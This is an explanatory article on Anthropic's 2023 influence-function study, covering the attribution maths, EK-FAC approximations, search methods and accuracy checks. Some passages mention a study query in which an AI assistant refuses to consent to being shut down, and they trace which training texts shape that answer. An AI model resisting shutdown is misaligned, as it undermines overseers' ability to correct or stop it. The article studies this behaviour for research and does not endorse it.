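# Tracing language-model behaviour to training data: Anthropic's 2023 influence-function study and its tests on open models and datasets

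## What does it mean to trace an output to training data?

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. Developers use it to debug models and choose data, and it also bears on who should be credited or paid when a model learns from their work. In August 2023 the AI company Anthropic applied one attribution technique, influence functions, to four of its own research language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that larger models learn from text that is more abstractly related to their outputs. Anthropic released neither the models nor their training data, so outside researchers have to test such conclusions on other models.

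A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as examples of how an assistant should answer. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for pretrained models, even when the answer they were studying came from a fine-tuned assistant.

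Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction.

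### The direct answer and its price

Tracing an output to a training example means asking how the model's predictions would change without that example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought influence functions into modern machine learning, framed the question this way. Leave-one-out retraining answers it directly by removing the example, training again, and comparing the two models.

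In 2017, Koh and Liang called retraining a model without each training example in turn "prohibitively slow", and the number of runs grows with the data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Even that corpus contains about 11 million sequences of 512 tokens, the length Anthropic used, and a full leave-one-out study would need a training run for each of them.

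One run per example might not be enough. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random batches, so two runs on identical data generally produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). The effect of dropping one document can easily be smaller than that difference, in which case the experimenter has to do several runs with the document and several without it, then compare the averages.

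Researchers have found several ways to avoid the heavy computation of retraining a model once for each training example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists methods that follow the course of training, methods that compress the gradients, and methods that retrain on random subsets of the data. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, need no retraining. They start from the finished model and estimate how it would change if one example counted for slightly more or less.

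### The influence formula

Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on a training example $z$, and $\theta^\star$ for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the $N$ training examples. Now give one example, $z_m$, an extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon=1/N$ adds a second copy of $z_m$, and setting $\epsilon=-1/N$ removes the copy already there. Let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, say the log-probability that the model gives to a certain completion after a certain prompt. (The prompt and completion together are the influence query.) Then

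$$f(\theta^\star(\epsilon))-f(\theta^\star)\ \approx\ -\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)\;\epsilon .$$

Everything to the left of $\epsilon$ on the right-hand side is the influence of $z_m$ on the query. This expression is easiest to read from right to left.

The training gradient, $\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$, is the push that the example exerts on the parameters. It is close to zero for a text that the model already predicts almost perfectly. Conversely, Koh and Liang point out that examples with high loss get more influence and that outliers can dominate the result.

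$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the optimum in each direction. Its inverse converts a push on the parameters into a movement, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it is steep. Koh and Liang describe $H$ as the "resistance" of the other training points. If moving in some direction barely changes the loss on the rest of the data, a single example can move the model a long way in that direction.

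The query gradient, $\nabla f(\theta^\star)$, picks out the parameter changes that affect the completion's probability, so even a large change doesn't count if it leaves that probability the same. The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss.

At the optimum $\theta^\star$, the average gradient is zero. Giving $z_m$ extra weight $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$ to it, and the parameters shift by $\Delta\theta$ until the resulting change in the average gradient, roughly $H\Delta\theta$, cancels the added term. So $\Delta\theta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$, and multiplying by the query gradient gives the formula.

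Leaving out the middle factor, the inverse Hessian, can give wrong results. Koh and Liang tried this on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image came out as helpful, and every image with the other label came out as harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

The sign of an influence score means different things in different papers. When $f$ is a log-probability, a positive influence means that the example supports the output. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. The sign is reversed in papers that measure influence on the query's loss.

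### A worked example

Suppose a model summarises the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with one parameter, $\theta$. The loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so $\theta^\star=3$. Its second derivative is 1 everywhere, so $H=1$. At $\theta^\star$, the gradient of the loss on $z$ is $3-z$. For the number 6, the gradient is $-3$, so the influence of 6 on the parameter is $-1\times(-3)=3$.

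There are four data points, so adding a second copy of the 6 means $\epsilon=\tfrac14$, and the formula predicts that the mean rises by $3\times\tfrac14=0.75$. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 6, 6 is 3.6, so it actually rises by 0.6. Removing the 6 means $\epsilon=-\tfrac14$, and the formula predicts a fall of 0.75. The mean of 1, 2, 3 is 2, so it actually falls by 1.

In so simple a case the exact response has a closed form:

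$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=3+\frac{3\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

The influence estimate is the straight line $3+3\epsilon$, which touches this curve at $\epsilon=0$. It omits the denominator $1+\epsilon$. Adding a second 6 raises the parameter, but it also adds curvature to the loss, which makes the parameter harder to move, so the rise is $0.75/1.25=0.6$. Deleting the 6 removes some of the curvature, so the parameter falls by $0.75/0.75=1$. The approximation uses the curvature of the original data in both cases, so it predicts a change of 0.75 in either direction.

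The same error runs through the other points.

| Point | Influence on $\theta$ | Predicted move if removed | Actual move if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +3 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

Every actual move is 4/3 of the predicted one, so the predicted ranking is right even though the sizes are wrong. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) restates the exact rule for linear regression, in which the true effect of removing a point is the influence estimate divided by one minus the point's leverage. Leverage measures how much the fit at a point depends on that point itself. When estimating a mean of four numbers, every point has leverage ¼, so every estimate is off by the same factor of 4/3. In regression generally, leverage differs from point to point, and Hu and colleagues construct a case in which the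 point with the highest influence score is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most.

With millions of training examples, the average leverage is tiny and this error mostly disappears. But it can persist for a text that is nearly the only source on some subject, and investigators often want to find such texts.

The calculation also needs a query, for which we use $f(\theta)=-\tfrac12(\theta-5)^2$. This is higher the closer the model comes to 5. Its gradient at 3 is 2, so the influence of the 6 on the query is $-2\times1\times(-3)=6$. The formula therefore predicts that $f$ will rise by 1.5 if we add a second copy of the 6 and fall by 1.5 if we remove it. In fact, $f$ rises by 1.02 and falls by 2.5. These errors are larger than before because the formula also replaces the curve $f$ with a straight line.

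Leave-one-out retraining, even done perfectly, would also understate the importance of a passage that occurs many times, and web text is full of repeated passages. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 6 is 3.6. Deleting one 6 lowers the mean by 0.6, but deleting both lowers it by 1.6, well over twice as much. Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression, the effect of removing all copies of a point always exceeds the sum of the effects of removing each copy alone.

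Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score has a definite meaning only after one specifies the behaviour to be measured, the change to the data, and the training process that follows the change. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough for them to compute the counterfactuals accurately. Even with accurate counterfactuals, removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings. Two attribution methods that disagree may therefore both be correct, because they may be measuring different effects.

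### Networks that are not at a unique optimum

The derivation above requires the loss to have a single lowest point and the model to be exactly at that point. Neural networks meet neither condition, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge.

First, the optimal parameters may not be unique. Suppose the toy model has two parameters and predicts with their sum. Any pair that adds up to 3 is now optimal. The loss stays the same when one parameter rises by as much as the other falls, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Retraining from another starting point would end at a different pair. Large networks have many such flat directions.

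The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the matrix invertible and amounts to a penalty on moving away from the present parameters. In the two-parameter model, the predicted response of the sum becomes $6\epsilon/(2+\lambda)$, which is close to the old $3\epsilon$ when $\lambda$ is small. However, damping biases the result against flat directions. With $\lambda=0.1$, it shrinks movement along a direction of curvature 10 by about 1%, and movement along a direction of curvature 0.001 by a factor of about 100.

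Stopping training early can also distort the measured effect of an example. Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting. Suppose the one-parameter model had stopped at 2 on its way to 3. Adding a second 6 and training to the end gives 3.6, an apparent effect of 1.6, but 1.0 of that comes from finishing the original training. Deleting the 6 and training to the end gives 2, the value the model already had, so in a naive comparison the 6 would appear to have no effect.

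Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, dealt with this by changing the target. Their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the change in a trained model when one example gains or loses weight in the objective while the model stays close to its present parameters and outputs. With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, it is the solution of

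$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the predictions on the training data have drifted from those of the trained model. This measure is a Bregman divergence, hence the name, and for squared loss it is half the squared difference. It effectively replaces the true answers with the model's own predictions as training targets, so the stopped model is optimal by definition. The second term is the example under study, and the third is the damping. If the toy model is stopped at 2 and damping is left out, adding a second 6 moves the parameter to 2.8, and none of that 0.8 change comes from unfinished training.

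The formula keeps its shape, with a different matrix in the middle:

$$-\,\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s).$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near $\theta^s$. Its curvature is never negative, so adding the damping always makes it invertible. For a large network, $G$ is far too big to store, so Anthropic used a compact approximation called EK-FAC.

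Bae and colleagues divided the gap between an influence estimate and true leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three arise because the estimate describes a different procedure from retraining, one that starts from the trained model instead of from scratch, penalises movement away from it, and uses a model that has not converged. The other two are errors from using a straight-line approximation and from inverting the matrix inexactly. In their experiments, all on small models, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap.

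It is debatable whether the new question is the one people want answered. Bae and colleagues argue that the usual uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need exact retraining. That is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but less so for explaining where a behaviour came from. A text can help an ability form early in training, yet the finished model may change little when that text is given slightly more weight. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such effects. They checked their estimates against the PBRF but did not address how well the PBRF captures the training process.

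Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions differently, by relating them to unrolled differentiation, which traces the effect of one example through the sequence of training steps. Unrolled differentiation tends to be more accurate than influence functions but takes more compute. The researchers prove, under assumptions that do not include a single-bowl loss, that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training runs long enough. On their account, the aim is to predict how a change in the training data shifts the distribution of models that random training could produce.

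### Who can compute which part

What the developer has published determines how much of the formula an outsider can evaluate. With an API-only model, outsiders can only send and receive text through the developer's interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, but the training data stays private. With an open-corpus model, such as Pythia or OLMo, both the parameters and the training data are public.

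| Part of the formula | API only | Open-weight | Open-corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Curvature ($G$) | No | Only from substitute text | Yes, from the training data |
| Training gradient | No | For any text one supplies, with no way to tell whether the model trained on it | For the actual training examples |
| Leave-one-out retraining | No | No | Possible in principle, at full cost |

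An API sometimes returns probabilities, which give the value of $f$ for a query, but it does not return the gradients needed to start the calculation.

With open weights, an investigator can compute the query gradient exactly, and can also compute the gradient of any candidate text to estimate the effect of adding it to the training set. But the investigator has to guess the candidates, so the search cannot find a document known only to the developer. The curvature $G$ is a less obvious problem. It is an average over the training data, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that fitting the standard approximations takes at least one pass over that data. Someone who has only the weights must fit the approximations on other text, so the scores depend on the curvature of a corpus that the model was not trained on.

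An open corpus makes all the factors available, at least for models small enough to process. It also allows the retraining test, in which researchers retrain the model with chosen examples removed or added and check whether the predicted change occurs. For the largest open models, this test takes as much computation as the original training, so researchers mostly run it on small models or remove a whole class of documents at once instead of a single text.

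## How did Anthropic compute influence for models of up to 52 billion parameters?

The influence formula multiplies the query gradient, the inverse of the damped curvature matrix $G+\lambda I$, and the gradient of a training text. Computing the query gradient takes little compute, just one forward and one backward pass of the model over a short text. The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries. Each training gradient also takes little compute, but a search needs one for every text it covers.

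The order of multiplication matters a good deal. With the completion's log-probability as $f$, Grosse and colleagues first computed for each query

$$v_q=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla f(\theta^s).$$

The influence of a training text $z_m$ is then $-v_q^\top\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s)$, a dot product. The method uses the matrix inverse only once per query, however many training texts it searches.

Before 2023, researchers usually estimated $v_q$ by iteration, with an algorithm called LiSSA that never writes $G$ down. It starts from $r_0=\nabla f$ and repeats

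$$r_j=\nabla f+\bigl(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\bigr)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of the curvature from a small batch of data and $\alpha$ is a small constant. When $r$ stops changing, $\alpha r$ equals $v_q$. Each repetition costs at least as much as a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of them, and the next query starts again from nothing. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

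Anthropic's alternative was to fit a compact approximation of $G$ once for each model and reuse it for every query.

### One layer's curvature from two small matrices

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. The approximation relies on the structure of an MLP layer's gradient. The layer multiplies its $M$ input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $P$ outputs $s=Wa$. (The small bias term doesn't affect the argument.) If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$, the gradient with respect to the weights at one token is $g\,a^\top$, so the gradient for each weight is the activation at its input times the gradient at its output.

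For a language model that ends by turning its outputs into probabilities, $G$ equals the average of each gradient multiplied by its transpose, $\mathbb E[\nabla\nabla^\top]$, provided that the gradients come from the model's own predictions. To compute them, the model is run on real text, each next token is sampled from the model's probabilities, and the gradient is taken as if that token were correct. Using the actual next token instead gives a different matrix, called the empirical Fisher, which has worse properties.

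The next step is to treat the layers as independent by setting to zero every entry of $G$ that pairs parameters in different layers, leaving one square block per weight matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the block covers 4 million weights and still has 16 trillion entries.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), an older method from neural-network optimisation, shrinks the block by also treating the activations and the output gradients as statistically independent:

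$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\bigl[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[gg^\top]=A\otimes S .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix out of copies of $S$, each multiplied by one entry of $A$. $A$ is an $M\times M$ matrix that describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ is a $P\times P$ matrix that does the same for the output gradients. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, $A$ and $S$ have 17 million entries in total, compared with 16 trillion in the full matrix.

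The inverse is also easy to compute, since $(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. If $V$ is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged as a matrix of the same shape as $W$, then its product with the inverse is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

K-FAC's assumption that activations and output gradients are independent can be badly wrong. Take a layer with a single weight and two equally common tokens. The activation and the output gradient are both 1 at one token and both 3 at the other. The weight's gradients are then 1 and 9, so the true curvature is $(1+81)/2=41$. K-FAC averages the squared activations and squared output gradients separately, getting 5 for each, and multiplies the averages to get 25. The influence formula divides by the curvature, so any influence through this weight comes out at 1.64 times its true size. If the activations are 1 and 3 but the output gradients are 3 and 1, the weight's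 gradient is 3 at both tokens and the true curvature is 9. K-FAC still gives 25, so the influence comes out at about a third of its true size.

### Refitting the eigenvalues

The "EK" in EK-FAC refers to a correction for this error. George, Laurent and colleagues proposed the correction in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) as a way to train networks faster.

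Any curvature matrix has perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it acts as multiplication by a number. That number is the direction's eigenvalue, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. The two factors can be written as $A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^\top$ and $S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^\top$, where the columns of each $Q$ are eigenvectors and each $\Lambda$ holds eigenvalues on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ are then the columns of $Q_A\otimes Q_S$, and its eigenvalues are all the products of one eigenvalue of $A$ with one of $S$. K-FAC therefore gets $MP$ eigenvalues, one for each weight, from only $M+P$ numbers.

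George and colleagues keep the directions and throw away the products. They rotate the gradients into the eigenvector directions and measure the average square along each one:

$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl((Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top\nabla\bigr)_i^2\Bigr],\qquad G_\ell\approx(Q_A\otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top .$$

A single weight has only one direction, so the refitted eigenvalue is exactly 41 in the first toy case and 9 in the second. With more weights, the curvature along each chosen direction is correct, but the approximation ignores interactions between directions.

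George and colleagues prove that, with these eigenvectors, no other eigenvalues approximate the true block with a smaller squared error over all its entries. By this measure, EK-FAC always approximates the curvature at least as well as K-FAC. But they add that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better product of its inverse with a gradient. Influence scores depend on that product, so the theorem is encouraging but does not show how accurate the scores are.

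A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every token, so the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens. For 512 tokens, the average square of that sum would be 512 times that of one token if the tokens contributed independently, and 512² (about 262,000) times if they all contributed the same thing. Grosse and colleagues expect the multiple to vary between these extremes from one direction to another. Directions for grammatical roles may be nearly independent from token to token, whereas directions for a document's topic may stay correlated over a long stretch. They fitted $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, but measured $\Lambda$ from the full summed gradients. This gives each direction the right overall size but, as they acknowledge, does not help if the directions themselves are poorly chosen.

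### Damping, and one multiplication per query

Grosse and colleagues set the damping separately for each layer, at a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue: $\lambda_\ell=0.1\times\text{mean}(\Lambda_\ell)$. Adding $\lambda_\ell I$ to the curvature just adds $\lambda_\ell$ to every eigenvalue, so the layer's part of $v_q$ is

$$Q_S\Bigl[(Q_S^\top V Q_A)\oslash(\Lambda+\lambda_\ell)\Bigr]Q_A^\top ,$$

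where $\oslash$ divides entry by entry, with the eigenvalues laid out in the same shape as $V$. The query gradient goes into the eigenvector directions, each coordinate shrinks according to its curvature, and the result goes back to the original coordinates. (The printed version of this line in Grosse and colleagues has the transposes the other way round, which doesn't match their own definition of $Q$. The version here follows George and colleagues.)

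At this setting, damping strongly suppresses flat directions. A direction with a hundredth of the average curvature responds one-eleventh as much as it would without damping. Neural networks' loss surfaces tend to have very uneven curvature, so a few steep directions probably raise the average well above the curvature of many others. For those flatter directions, the score depends mostly on the damping and hardly at all on the measured curvature.

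Finding the eigenvectors takes the most computation, but it happens only once per model. After that, each query needs only a few matrix multiplications. In tests against the PBRF, EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was much faster when there were several queries.

Grosse and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with a simpler score that leaves out the curvature matrix and just multiplies the two gradients. They used the 810-million-parameter model and 100,000 sampled training sequences. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. EK-FAC's top result was a talk about the 300 Spartans that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the query, while the plain gradient product's was a papercraft tutorial with no clear connection to it. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained one of the query's key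 terms, compared with 10 for the plain product, though shared keywords are a crude test of relevance.

### Memory, and the shortcut for the largest model

EK-FAC has to store the eigenvectors of $A$, the eigenvectors of $S$, and one eigenvalue per weight. Relative to the layer's own $MP$ weights, that comes to

$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac MP+\frac PM+1 .$$

A layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs has a storage overhead of 3 times the size of its weights. Transformer MLPs usually widen the input fourfold and then narrow it again. For the widening layer, with $P=4M$, the overhead is $\tfrac14+4+1=5.25$ times the size of the weights, mostly from the $P\times P$ eigenvector matrix for the wide side. The narrowing layer, with $M=4P$, has the same overhead.

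An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), gives a basis for estimating how much EK-FAC must store. It describes a family of research models, the largest of which also has 52 billion parameters, and each model's width is 128 times its number of layers. With the usual fourfold widening in the MLPs, the largest model would have roughly 64 layers of width 8,192. Each MLP weight matrix would then have about 268 million weights, and the eigenvectors for its wide side alone would fill about 1.1 billion numbers. Over the whole network, EK-FAC would store about 180 billion numbers, more than three times the model's parameter count. The 52-billion-parameter model in the influence study may have had different proportions, but its storage needs would be of a similar size.

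For that model only, Grosse and colleagues cut $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each, ignoring correlations between the two halves of the layer's inputs and between the two halves of its outputs. Each matrix then consists of two squares of half the width, which together hold half as many numbers. If the method still keeps one eigenvalue per weight, the overhead for a fourfold layer falls from 5.25 to about 3.1.

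Anthropic tested the block version's accuracy on the 810-million-parameter model, where it could also run full EK-FAC. Over five queries, using blocks slightly lowered the scores' correlation with those from full EK-FAC and saved substantial memory. That is reassuring, but the test used the smallest model, and Anthropic needed the block version for the largest. Comparisons between the 52-billion-parameter model and the other three therefore involve scores from slightly different approximations.

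### A gradient for every candidate text

Once the inverse is dealt with, the training gradients become the main expense. Computing a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars for models of the time. A naive search would incur that cost again for every query. The team tried two ways to reduce it.

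One was to discard most of the corpus before computing any gradients. TF-IDF is a standard technique from search engines that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Grosse and colleagues used a variant that counts only whether a token appears in a document, so the score reduces to a sum over the query's tokens that occur there. With $C$ documents in the corpus, a token that appears in $n$ of them adds

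$$\log\frac{C+1}{n+0.5}.$$

In a corpus of a million documents, a token shared with the query adds about 0.7 to a sequence's score if it appears in half of the documents, and about 9.2 if it appears in only 100. One rare token therefore counts as much as about thirteen common ones. For each query, the researchers kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences and computed gradients only for those.

The TF-IDF filter selects passages that share tokens with the query, but one of the study's main goals was to learn whether models learn from texts with little overlap. The filter may discard a passage that makes the same point as the query in entirely different words before anyone computes its influence. It also makes queries harder to compare, because a difference between their lists of influential texts could reflect either a real difference in influence or a difference in which documents passed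 the filter. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge both problems and used unfiltered text for most of their analyses. They kept TF-IDF for questions about copying, where the bias does little harm because a text that the model had copied would share many tokens with the output.

The other way was query batching. The gradient of a training text doesn't depend on the query, so a single pass over the data can serve many queries if all their $v_q$ stay in memory throughout. The $v_q$ can't be stored in full, because each is as large as the part of the model under study. Writing the training gradients to disk instead doesn't help, because reading one back takes longer than recomputing it.

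Query batching works because these matrices compress well. A layer's gradient for a text is a sum of one term $g\,a^\top$ per token, so its rank, the number of such terms needed to build it, can't exceed the number of tokens. Multiplying by the inverse in plain K-FAC would preserve this limit, but the entry-by-entry division in EK-FAC doesn't, so $v_q$ could need many more terms. In practice, Grosse and colleagues found that 32 terms were enough, with negligible error compared with scores from the full version on the 52-billion-parameter model. A 32-term version of an 8,192 by 32,768 matrix takes 1.3 million numbers instead of 268 million, roughly a 200-fold saving, so they could hold hundreds of queries in memory.

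They used this method to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences per query, or about 5 billion tokens. To choose that number, they asked how much random text they would need to find ten sequences at least as influential as the ten best from the TF-IDF search. They estimated about 5 million sequences for most queries by extrapolating from the distribution of scores in a smaller scan, then doubled it. This comparison is sensible for factual queries, but the ten best TF-IDF results may be easy to match when a query shares few words with its real sources.

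The study scanned ten million sequences, a small part of a pretraining corpus. The earlier Anthropic family of models trained on 400 billion tokens. If the 2023 models saw a similar amount, the scan covered a little over 1% of it, and any particular document had about a 1 in 80 chance of being included. The study's "top influential sequences" are therefore the top of a sample, and Grosse and colleagues say that they probably missed more influential texts. A scan like this can show what kind of text influences an answer, but it is much less suited to finding the specific page a model learned something from, unless copies of that page are common.

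A later paper, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, describes a search of more than 160 billion tokens, about thirty times as much text as 10 million sequences, with no subsampling or filtering beforehand. The model had 8 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as Anthropic's largest.

### Splitting a score by layer and by token

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, the total score is a sum of separate scores, one for each layer. The training gradient is itself a sum over the tokens of the training text, so the score divides further:

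$$\mathcal I_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\nabla f_\ell^\top\,(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\ell,t},$$

where $\hat G_\ell$ is the EK-FAC approximation for layer $\ell$ and $\nabla L_{\ell,t}$ is the part of that layer's gradient that arises at token $t$. Grosse and colleagues used the layer split to ask whether the lower, middle and upper parts of the network learn from different kinds of text. The clean split is a product of the approximation. With the exact matrix, the inverse would mix the layers, and part of the influence would belong to pairs of layers instead of to any one of them.

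The paper uses the token split to shade the phrases in a training text that contribute most to its influence. The parameter update that teaches a model to predict "George" happens at the token before it, so in "President George Washington" the shading falls on "President". The update at each token also depends on the rest of the passage, because the activations there carry information from earlier tokens and the gradients carry information from later ones. A shaded token may therefore be a punctuation mark where the network gathers the meaning of a sentence. Grosse and colleagues also got little insight from whether a single token's contribution was positive or negative, and recommend using the shading only to find the part of a text that matters.

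They worked out a sharper version, which estimates the effect of erasing one token as a prediction target. It moves the model's parameters a small step $\alpha$ in the direction $v_q$, which makes the query's completion more likely, and then checks which tokens of the training text have also become more likely:

$$\text{influence of target token }t\;\approx\;\frac{\log p(y_t\mid x_t;\,\theta^s+\alpha v_q)-\log p(y_t\mid x_t;\,\theta^s)}{\alpha}.$$

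Here $y_t$ is the target token and $x_t$ is the text before it. Two forward runs of the model give the result for every token at once. A similar calculation with two backward runs estimates the effect of removing a token from the input.

For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the simple split highlighted the word "of" in the most influential sequence. The erasure versions highlighted "water" as an input and "hydrogen" as a target, as one would hope. The paper's illustrations still mainly use the simple split.

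Grosse and colleagues also used the token-level influences to choose which sequences to show in the study. They noticed that sequences whose influence was concentrated in only a few tokens often seemed unrelated to the query. To measure this concentration, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token influences by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 when a single token has all the influence, about 0.71 when two tokens share it equally, and 0.58 when three do. They marked sequences with a ratio above two thirds as spurious and, unless they noted otherwise, showed the most influential sequence below that threshold.

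The researchers say they don't know whether those sequences come from errors in the method or from a real pattern of influence. If the pattern is real, the filter hides some of what the models learn from, specifically the part least related to the queries by theme. For several queries, the paper includes crowdworkers' summaries of the top sequences with the marked ones left in, so readers can judge the filter's effect there.

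### The models and the queries

Grosse and colleagues ran the pipeline on pretrained models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They list 29 queries presented in the paper.

| Kind of query | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 7 | The first President of the United States was George Washington |
| Maths, code and physics | 5 | A word problem about selling clips to friends |
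| Famous quotations | 6 | The opening line of *Anna Karenina* |
| An assistant describing itself or playing a role | 6 | The refusal to be shut down |
| Translation | 2 | A paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, from English to Mandarin |
| Other | 3 | A comic account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister |

Eleven of these, including most of the striking ones, are exchanges with an early version of Anthropic's conversational assistant. That assistant ran on a model larger than any of the four, so the study measured influence on smaller models that might never have written those answers on their own.

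According to Grosse and colleagues, a high influence score suggests that a text helped make a response one that the pretrained model could give before fine-tuning. It doesn't explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave that response rather than another. Because the patterns of influence changed considerably with model size, they were also unsure how far their conclusions apply to the model that gave the answers.

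Extending the method to fine-tuning is harder than running it on a second dataset. Many parameter settings fit a small fine-tuning set equally well, so the outcome depends heavily on which of them the training algorithm tends to reach. Influence functions do not model this tendency, which in a language model also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a post that presents the study to a wider audience, says the researchers most wanted to extend the work to fine-tuning because their alignment methods depend on it.

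The calculation is also limited to MLP weights. It holds the attention weights and the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) fixed, as if training could not change them. Grosse and colleagues defend this by arguing that MLP weights make up most of a transformer's parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They concede that they probably missed influence through the other parameters. This omission likely matters less for facts than for abilities that depend on moving information between tokens, such as copying a pattern from earlier in a prompt.

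According to a footnote in the paper, the four models are different from the ones behind Claude, Anthropic's commercial assistant. The study therefore did not examine a production model, although Anthropic had full access to its own weights and training data.

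## How well do influence scores predict what retraining would do?

Anthropic's published scores rely on a linear approximation, damping, EK-FAC and a restriction to MLP weights, so only experiments can settle whether they still predict anything. Grosse and colleagues thought leave-one-out retraining would take too much compute and, following Bae and colleagues, that it was the wrong target. They instead compared their scores with the PBRF, which keeps the model close to its trained state.

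### Anthropic's own check

Grosse and colleagues weren't confident they could minimise the PBRF's objective accurately for a large model, so they ran two checks. On small standard datasets (two regression problems, handwritten digits, and images of clothes and everyday objects), they trained small networks and minimised the objective until it converged. On the 810-million-parameter language model, they approximated the solution with many optimiser steps for five queries, including the refusal to be shut down and the question of how economists measure inflation.

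In each setting, Anthropic's researchers took 500 random training points and measured the Pearson correlation between influence scores and PBRF values. This correlation is 1 when the paired values lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. EK-FAC matched LiSSA, and both beat the plain product of gradients, so including the curvature matrix improves the estimates.

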